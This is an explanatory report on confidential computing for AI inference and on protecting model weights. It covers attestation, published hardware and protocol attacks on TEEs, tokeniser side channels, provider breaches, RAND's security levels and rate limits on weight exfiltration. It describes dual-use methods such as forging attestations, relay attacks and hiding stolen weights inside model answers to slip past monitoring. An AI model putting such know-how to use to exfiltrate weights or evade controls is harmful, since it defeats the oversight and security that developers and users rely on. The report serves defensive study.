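A model has to process prompts in readable form because methods for computing on encrypted data aren't yet practical for AI services, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Confidential computing confines the readable text to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the operator can't read.

Suppose someone sends the blood test question to a service of this kind. The provider runs a confidential virtual machine, a complete virtual computer inside a TEE. The processor encrypts everything this machine writes to memory with a key that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can obtain, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

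When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters even one line of the program.

The software then generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the protected memory. When the machine restarts, the private key is lost and the software generates a new pair, as Bednar explains in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*.

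Next, the chip signs a statement, called the attestation, that contains the measurement and identifies the public key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.

The user's app compares the measurement with those published for software that outsiders can inspect. If one matches, the app encrypts the question with the public key and sends it. If the provider had changed the software to save prompts, the measurement would be different and the app would not send the question.

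A model's owner can protect the weights in a similar way. The owner gives a cloud company an encrypted copy and releases the decryption key only to software with the approved measurement.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

The model runs mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the prompt has to leave the protected processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with this. Designers can attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE and treat the GPU as part of that TEE, or use a GPU with its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100.

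A GPU of the latter kind receives the prompt and the weights in encrypted form and decrypts them in its own memory. Outside software can't read that memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU's processor. NVIDIA also disables profiling tools and precise timers in this mode, because they could leak information about the data.

GPUs that run a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 encrypts this traffic too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the customer checks one attestation from the Intel processor and another from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both checks succeed.

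### Who uses it

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services on confidential hardware, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages, which Meta's servers otherwise can't read because they are end-to-end encrypted. In September 2026, Meta announced that it was extending the system to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

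The Canadian developer Cohere launched an encrypted version of Model Vault the same month. Model Vault gives each business customer a separate installation of Cohere's models, and the encrypted version costs no more than the standard one. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the encrypted version combines Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner couldn't establish whether the system runs the attestation check for every request or only when the machine starts.

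OpenAI and Anthropic have published designs, but neither seems to have moved its main products to confidential hardware. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles, and Anthropic has also described software for loading models into confidential virtual machines. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

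OpenAI is also testing a way to look for misuse without reading customers' text. Its existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention assess each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who spreads a harmful project over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests. The stored text stays with the customer, or with OpenAI in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the conversation. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report it. The announcement doesn't say that the checks run in TEEs, but in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI presents confidential computing and attestation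 as tools for this kind of work.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with protection on and off on a machine with eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on 4 GPUs | About 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on 8 GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, SGLang with unsuitable settings | 35% to 39% |
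| Training on 8 GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The GPUs do arithmetic as fast with protection as without it, but communication takes longer. Every command from the processor to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer because the two chips encrypt the messages between them. In one test, the processor sent about 181 commands for each step of the answer, and a step took 6.4 milliseconds with protection and 2.6 without. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence of commands and launched it with a single command, a step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without.

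GPUs that work together also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and better software can't remove the resulting slowdown. This is one reason MiniMax-M2.7 lost more speed on eight GPUs than on four. The exchange is heaviest while the model processes the prompt, so a service that processes long documents and gives one-word answers slows down more than one that gives long answers.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes, or the overhead when a provider runs prefill and decode on separate machines and has to send the KV cache between them. Some large services work this way, so the 1% to 3% overhead may not apply to them. Still, it is small compared with the overhead of switching off a shared prefix cache or giving each customer a separate machine.

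### When the attacker can touch the machine

In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), researchers broke the protection of Intel and AMD servers using a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up.

The device exploits these processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Without decrypting anything, someone who watches the memory can therefore recognise a value that a program has used before.

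An Intel machine uses a secret key to certify its attestations. When the machine signs with this key, the software splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. The researchers recognised which scrambled entry the software picked each time, and from this they worked out the number and then the key. With the key, they could sign attestations for any software, including software running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run a language model application on an unprotected GPU while appearing to use confidential computing. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

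Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer device that is harder to notice, a small circuit board that someone can install in minutes. The board drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current. The old data still decrypt correctly, and neither Intel's nor AMD's memory encryption can detect that they are out of date. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestations. The board works with memory running at full speed, whereas the device used in TEE.fail needed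 it to run more slowly than normal.

Intel and AMD expect data centres to keep attackers away from their machines, which is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers. But many customers want confidential computing because they don't trust the operator, who has access to the machines. The operator also controls the operating system, which TEE.fail had to modify for its attack.

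The proposed fixes check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Some services now accept attestations only from specific processors that they know are in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to. Such checks would stop a stranger from running a forged service at home, but the customer would still have to trust whoever guards the building, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

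### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

An attestation covers only the data that the hardware measured. Meta hired Trail of Bits to audit Private Processing in WhatsApp before launching it, and the auditors found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*).

One problem was that the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had computed the measurement. Someone inside Meta could have added a setting that loaded extra code, which might have copied every message to another server. The measurement would have stayed the same, so users' phones would have accepted the machine as genuine.

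The measurement also didn't cover the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied a table listing a nonexistent device and given that device access to the protected memory.

The phones also checked whether the machine's AMD firmware had the latest security updates, but they relied on the version number that the firmware reported. An attacker who had broken into an old version could have made it report a newer number. AMD's signed certificate contains a version number that the firmware can't forge, and the phones now check that instead.

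Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before the launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and explained why in the published audit report. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems were gaps in Meta's implementation rather than flaws in confidential computing itself, but that other companies were likely to make similar mistakes.

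Apple's Private Cloud Compute has had flaws too. In July 2026, the security company Sentry reported in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) that one of its researchers had earned $150,000 for finding one.

### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

The WhatsApp audit also found that Meta's attestations originally contained nothing specific to the connection, which led to a dispute about the repair. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have saved its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta then added a random number to each attestation. The phone chooses a new number for every connection, so an old attestation no longer works.

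Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, argue that this doesn't prevent a relay attack, in which an attacker gets between the phone and the server. The attacker accepts the phone's connection, opens another one to a genuine protected machine and passes on the phone's random number. The machine returns a valid attestation containing that number, and the attacker forwards it to the phone. The phone's check succeeds, but the connection ends at the attacker's computer, so the attacker can read the prompt.

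The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection while the connection is being set up. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found relay attacks on all seven. In July 2026, they listed the systems of Meta, Edgeless Systems and Cocos AI as vulnerable. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, points out that Trail of Bits hadn't used formal methods of this kind and had missed the attack. However, the auditors had recommended a stronger design than the one Meta chose.

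A model of a protocol shows that the design allows an attack, but not how hard the attack would be against a live service. The difficulty also varies by system. In the Edgeless and Cocos AI systems, the attestation includes the server's public key, so the attacker first has to steal the matching private key. Meta's design, as the researchers model it, doesn't require this theft. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI. It says that stealing the key would require physical access or a side channel, and it lists no patch.

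The researchers recommend performing the attestation after the two sides have set up the connection and computed its secret keys. The attestation can then include a value derived from those keys. A relay involves two connections with different keys, so the value in a forwarded attestation wouldn't match. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to the current connection without requiring changes to existing applications.

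A connection can also end at a protected machine that belongs to someone else. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the protocols they studied checked what software a server ran but not whose server it was. An attacker could redirect the connection to any machine, anywhere, that ran the same software in a TEE. An attacker who had broken into one such machine, perhaps with a device like the one in TEE.fail, could then receive prompts meant for all the others.

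### Watching the tokeniser

Encrypting memory hides its contents but not which parts a program uses. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used these access patterns to reconstruct prompts on Intel servers without physical access, acting as a malicious operator who controls the hypervisor. The hypervisor can temporarily block parts of a virtual machine's memory and detect which one the machine tries to use next. It can also time its own memory accesses to find out which 64-byte pieces the machine has just used.

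The tokeniser is a good target because it runs on the ordinary processor and looks up pieces of the prompt in tables. For the word "BPE" with a space in front, it starts with four characters and looks up each neighbouring pair (space and B, B and P, P and E). It joins the pair with the highest priority and looks up the new neighbours. If it next looks up "space-B" with P, it must have joined the space to the B. An observer who knows where each table entry is in memory can follow these steps and work out the word.

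The reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Gemma 3. The attacker needed to record each prompt only once. In the Detokenization Leaks attack, which reconstructed answers, a spy program had to share a processor core with the victim's software. An operator already controls the whole machine and can decide when that software runs.

Intel's security guarantees for TDX don't cover side channels of this kind, so preventing them is up to software developers. One way is to use oblivious RAM, which makes the tokeniser's memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt is. In one version, the software stores the table in a random order and never reads the same place twice between shuffles. If it needs an entry again, it gets that entry from a small private store and reads a dummy entry from the table as cover. When it runs out of dummies,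 it has to reshuffle the whole table, which takes a long time.

Lee, Wang and colleagues tested a different version that needs no big reshuffle, and it made the tokeniser about 19 times slower. Tokenising is normally a small part of the work, so the time to first token rose to 3.1 times its usual length on average. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU, where the operator can't watch its memory accesses, made tokenising more than 600 times slower.

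*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that relies on a tokeniser's tables never changing. The system keeps several shuffled copies of the tables and reshuffles one while others are in use. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can start on one chunk while the processor tokenises the next. With prompts of a realistic length, three of the four models tested took no longer to begin answering than with an ordinary tokeniser. The operator can still see how long the prompt is.

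### Approved software that exposes data

Phala was among the providers affected by the thefts that Dragos detected with planted secrets. Miller reports that the server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE wasn't protecting the requests. The intruder also had to get into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. The hardware worked as designed. An open-source developer had earlier warned Phala that production traffic was passing through software in a development mode.

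Phala seems to have lost much of its business because of the incident. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent nothing after 11 November. Miller believes Phala was one of the three providers OpenRouter removed.

The intruder who broke into NEAR AI exploited a flaw inside the TEE. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can also run code, and NEAR AI hadn't set the password meant to protect it. The intruder reached this function through a flaw in the company's proxy, the program that receives requests from outside. The TEE didn't prevent this because it keeps outsiders out but doesn't restrict programs already inside it.

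NEAR AI publishes its configuration, so outsiders could have noticed the problem. Teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, reviewed every version of the software from July onwards. In August it pointed out that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy separated them from the internet. But it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

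Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw in Venice, a service that passes encrypted prompts to Phala and NEAR AI. The customer's app sends a public key with each prompt, and the protected machine encrypts the answer with that key. The key travels outside the encrypted prompt and through Venice's own server, where an insider or intruder could replace it with their own key and read the answers.

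Bednar audited a gateway that Phala runs for Venice's customers. The gateway used a development version of its software and assembled some of its code at start-up, so the attestation didn't establish exactly what was running. It also didn't show whether the operator had a key giving full access. An app that checks only for a valid signature would accept such a machine. Bednar still considers the arrangement better than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs, because customers can see at least part of what is running.

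### Public logs of approved software

A measurement is useful only if someone knows what software it belongs to. An operator could approve one version for the public and another that saves prompts for a single target. To prevent this, a company can list every approved version in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change. Apple logs all the software it runs on Private Cloud Compute, and its devices send requests only to servers whose software matches the log, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Apple could still approve a version that spies on users, but it would have to list that version in the public log.

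A log also lets an auditor find out later what a provider was running on a particular day. That could help after a dispute like the one between Buckmaster and OpenAI, provided the software in question ran in a TEE.

To use the log, outsiders have to match each measurement to source code they can read. They do this by building the program themselves and checking that they get the same measurement. This is difficult because small differences in tools or timestamps change the result. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward making its builds reproducible but hadn't fully succeeded. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can check whether it records or exports data.

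Even then, someone has to find the mistakes in the code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which was a 2025 review of a shared component. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws.

### The first proofs

An audit can miss a mistake, as teemoon's did, but a mathematical proof can cover everything a program might do if the proof's assumptions hold. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, December 2026) presents two systems with proofs about how they handle private data.

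Verity is a service built for this purpose around Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its proofs show that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and is returned only through the encrypted connection of the customer who asked. This rules out mix-ups between customers. The proofs also cover how the service reuses private memory.

The other system, Bastion, uses llama2.c, a very small existing program for running Llama models, without changing it. The proof covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. It shows that the program can't create, change or delete files and can send output only through one private channel, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

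Both are far from a commercial service. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2,700 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but the parameter count may not be the main obstacle, since Bastion's proof holds for any weights in the format of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The software is a bigger problem, because a proof about llama2.c does not cover the programs that commercial providers use, such as vLLM and SGLang. These programs batch customers' requests, share caches and spread the work over many GPUs, and developers change them constantly.

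The customer also needs an attestation to know that the proved program is the one running. Kang and colleagues audited six confidential inference systems and found that attestation can fail to establish this. For example, a check could succeed even though the service was running the wrong model.

### Who is shut out, and whom the customer must still trust

Confidential computing affects the observers along a request's path very differently.

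| Observer | What the protection does when it works as designed | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network | Nothing beyond ordinary encryption | Size and timing of messages |
| Another customer | Keeps memory unreadable even after an escape from a container | Cache hits, if the approved software shares a prefix cache |
| A gateway | Hides the text, if the customer encrypts it for the protected machine | Anything sent outside the encryption |
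| An administrator, or an intruder in the operating system | Hides the text in memory | Prompt length and memory-access patterns |
| Someone who can attach a device to the memory | Not designed to stop them on Intel and AMD servers | Potentially everything |

The biggest change is in what the administrator and the intruder can read. In the largest breach Dragos found, the attacker was probably copying requests where they first arrived at the provider. If customers had encrypted their prompts for software inside a TEE, the attacker would have copied text they couldn't read.

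The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could in principle certify a fake machine. Bednar thinks this is unlikely, because a company such as Intel would ruin its reputation to help a much smaller one. The customer also has to trust whoever wrote the software inside the TEE and the app that checks the attestation. In WhatsApp's case, Meta wrote both. Outside researchers can examine the app, but most users install each update without knowing whether it still checks the attestation properly.

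Ordinary end-to-end encryption requires less trust than confidential hardware, since only the participants' devices hold the keys and no server has to read the message. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) conclude in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that confidential hardware doesn't resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging.

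How well the customer is protected also depends on who has the machine. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, so few people could attach a device to its servers unnoticed. An unknown reseller with a server at home could do it in private. If the reseller in France that Dragos caught had run an Intel server at home, the server's attestation would have given customers little protection unless they also checked its location.

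## How well are the models themselves guarded against theft?

No AI developer yet seems able to protect its models from the most capable states. A group that includes security staff from leading AI companies wants to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. The main target is a model's weights. These can take up a terabyte or more, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The methods used to build a model are harder to protect, because an employee can give some of them away in a single conversation.

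### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the whole model on machines where the developer has no logs and cannot intervene, whereas a stolen prompt reveals what one person asked. Anthropic warns that a thief could bypass its monitoring and safeguards this way. The thief can also study how the model processes a request, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous ones.

Running a stolen model costs far less than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in the memory of two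 machines with eight H100 GPUs each, which a small company could rent.

A developer can't take model weights back once copies are circulating. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include bribery, side channels, getting a spy hired and an armed break-in. A $180 gadget that looks like a USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other kinds of target.

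The experts also rated how likely different attackers would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They considered eight methods infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. The ratings are a rough consensus of opinion, not measured success rates. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states, especially about side channels and access to large stocks of undiscovered software flaws. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based only on publicly known attacks would be too low.

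### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system should usually be able to stop. The table gives RAND's upper limits for a single operation, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
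| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The leading states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones.

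Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These are some of the additions:

| Level | Buildings | Hardware and networks | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A cloud company's ordinary data centre | Multifactor login, access logs | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Guards, a record of visitors | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops | Regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Routine searches for intruders and hidden devices | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult | A programme to detect insider threats |
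| SL4 | More guards, no personal devices near the weights | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | Occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters | A completely isolated network | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some of them fail. Eight layers around one copy of the weights don't protect another copy that an engineer has left on a poorly secured server. SL5 requires the model to take a constant time to respond, which would remove some of the timing signals described earlier but delay answers that would otherwise be quick.

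In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to restrict access to the weights to at most a few dozen people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

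They did agree overwhelmingly on confidential computing as the next step. But because of attacks like TEE.fail and DDRop, the developer would also have to keep intruders away from the machines.

### Preparing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted for the group, sets out 43 controls in ten families. The draft dates from March and appeared as a paper in May, and its web version (2026) was updated on 4 June. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

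Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company might make more money by using its best model in-house than by selling access to it, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model.

Under the draft, the weights would stay in a "weight enclave", a group of isolated machines in a single building that run only tested and approved code. Researchers would work on a larger surrounding network that has no internet connection. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device wouldn't expose the traffic.

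All this equipment would be in rooms that meet US government standards for handling intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling of such rooms form an unbroken shell, almost always without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals in. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The racks holding the weights would have their own shielding, which would weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

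A company can't add much of this at short notice. Builders have to install the shielding during construction, and vetting enough staff takes time. The chips may take longest, because manufacturers have to design security features into them before production starts. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a trusted execution environment in the CPU to keep other software out of their memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU to do this itself, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. They advise AI companies to ask manufacturers for such features during the design stage.

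Some problems have no solution yet. Private companies can't investigate job applicants as thoroughly as a government can. Training requires huge amounts of outside data, and no one can reliably detect data designed to sabotage a model. The company's own security chief would certify the building, which may not provide much assurance.

The draft covers only development and in-house use. A public chatbot needs an internet connection, so its weights can't be on a network like this. RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 would require new, purpose-built hardware.

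### How long would it take to copy the weights?

The time needed to send a model out over a network is

time = number of weights × bits per weight / outgoing data rate

A trillion weights of one byte each are 8 trillion bits.

| Outgoing data rate | Time to copy a trillion one-byte weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

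At the lowest rate, the developer would have plenty of time to notice the theft, and the model might be out of date before the thief had all of it. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise it.

The calculation assumes the thief needs every weight at full precision. A version compressed to half a byte per weight would take half as long to steal. A model with 10 billion weights would take only nine days, even at 100 kilobits a second. The calculation also assumes only one way out. If ten enclaves each hold a copy and have their own limit, someone who has broken into all ten can take a tenth of the model from each and finish in three months. Someone could also carry the weights out on a portable drive, so a network limit must be combined with guards and searches.

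The larger difficulty is that a model also has to send out its answers. At about four bytes per token, an answer from GPT-5 at 65 tokens a second uses about 2 kilobits a second, so a limit of 100 kilobits a second leaves room for fewer than 50 answers at a time. That might suit a small research team that mostly needs summaries of results, but not a public service. One machine in LMSYS's set-up produced 22,300 tokens a second, which is about 700 kilobits a second of text. A thousand such machines would take about three hours to send out as much data as the whole model contains.

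A thief who controlled those machines could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. This would take much longer than three hours, since most of each answer would still have to make sense, but a limit on volume alone wouldn't prevent it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for hidden data and reducing the volume by removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the enclave. Random padding that conceals token lengths from eavesdroppers would also use up part of the allowance, unless the provider added it outside the enclave.

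RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some said they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a limit is far easier to tolerate in a research laboratory than in a popular chatbot.

A limit also does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the model's answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, although it produces an imitation rather than an exact copy.

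On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it limits the rate of outgoing data, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). The system can block unusual traffic that might be a theft. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, which suggests they weren't low enough yet. The announcement doesn't give the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to move the model weights to a network with no outside connection.

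### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A 500-word description of a new training method takes up about 3,000 bytes. Sending it out at 100 kilobits a second would take a quarter of a second, and an employee could remember it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, apply the organisation's framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a company one model it can use immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model it trains afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use the method.

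Even the most valuable ideas can be simple. The formula for attention, which today's language models depend on, fits on one line. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a glimpse of a screen may be enough.

The paper lists 44 ways to steal insights, six of them new to the framework. These include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into a revealing conversation and learning from people who have left the company. The 20 experts consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. AI tools can also leak secrets, for example if a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code shows one team another team's work.

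The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no single person can give all of it away. At the second of five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the fourth, employees may work remotely only from approved places and must report certain relationships. The company also plants false details to trace leaks, much as Dragos planted keys in its prompts. At the fifth, nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects or work remotely on the protected methods, and some staff may have to live on site.

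These rules could slow research considerably, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproofing, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which methods deserve this much protection, and they note that spreading some of them may do more good than harm.

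### What is known about developers' security?

Much of the public information comes from the developers. In 2025, Anthropic reported that employees who need access to the weights have to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that their access then expires. It also reported that 5.2% of its staff worked on security and related areas, and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early version of its security design. Anthropic thought it unlikely that anyone would misuse its model by stealing the weights.

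These measures were part of Anthropic's own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 wasn't meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated insiders", people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders such as a senior researcher, so it is the stricter standard on this point. However, ASL-3's limits on outgoing data resemble a measure that RAND reserves for SL4. Anthropic has released more capable models since then and may have strengthened its defences.

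In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic was keeping even these promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to withstanding corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Habryka argued that a team with an executive's backing could get to the machines and probably take the weights.

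Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections also applied in the cloud, with no exceptions. Another employee said that the policy didn't cover Habryka's scenario because it excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would call another company's executives "insiders". He estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

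The two sides mostly argued about what Anthropic had promised, and neither showed whether such a theft would succeed. Habryka himself estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. Anthropic could settle the technical question by publishing how it protects the weights in the cloud, but that might help attackers. Without those details, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for how well the weights are protected.

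The RAND researchers don't grade individual companies, but in 2024 they reported that many organisations had already adopted many of the lower-level measures. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might have the basic measures for protecting know-how. The best evidence about the highest level is the SL5 draft, which people from the industry helped to write. It sets a target two or three years away and includes chip features that aren't yet available, so it's unlikely that any developer has already reached SL5.

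If no theft from a leading developer had become public in the past two years, that would be only weak evidence of good security. Skilled state hackers often go unnoticed for years, and even a developer with a legal duty to report a theft has to discover it first.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, apparently without obtaining its weights. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, explains that Anthropic meant to prevent misuse by keeping the model on partners' and vendors' systems with strong access controls.

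A small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. According to Bloomberg's source, the group then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, two weeks after the access began.

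Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's system. According to The Next Web, the company had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. The published accounts describe people using the model but do not mention anyone copying its weights.

Limits on outgoing data couldn't have prevented this, because the group only needed the model's ordinary answers. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the accounts or the vendor's connection, though the group could still keep any answers it had saved. Neither step would affect someone running their own copy of the model.

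## Can an outsider tell which model is answering?

A customer who pays for a particular model can't easily confirm that it wrote the answers. Someone who has a copy of the model can detect some substitutions with a few hundred requests, but the leading closed models have no public copies. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can work for closed models too, but few services offer attestation, and it can succeed even when the wrong model is answering. Proving an answer cryptographically takes roughly 40 to 95 times as long as generating it.

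### What a provider can change

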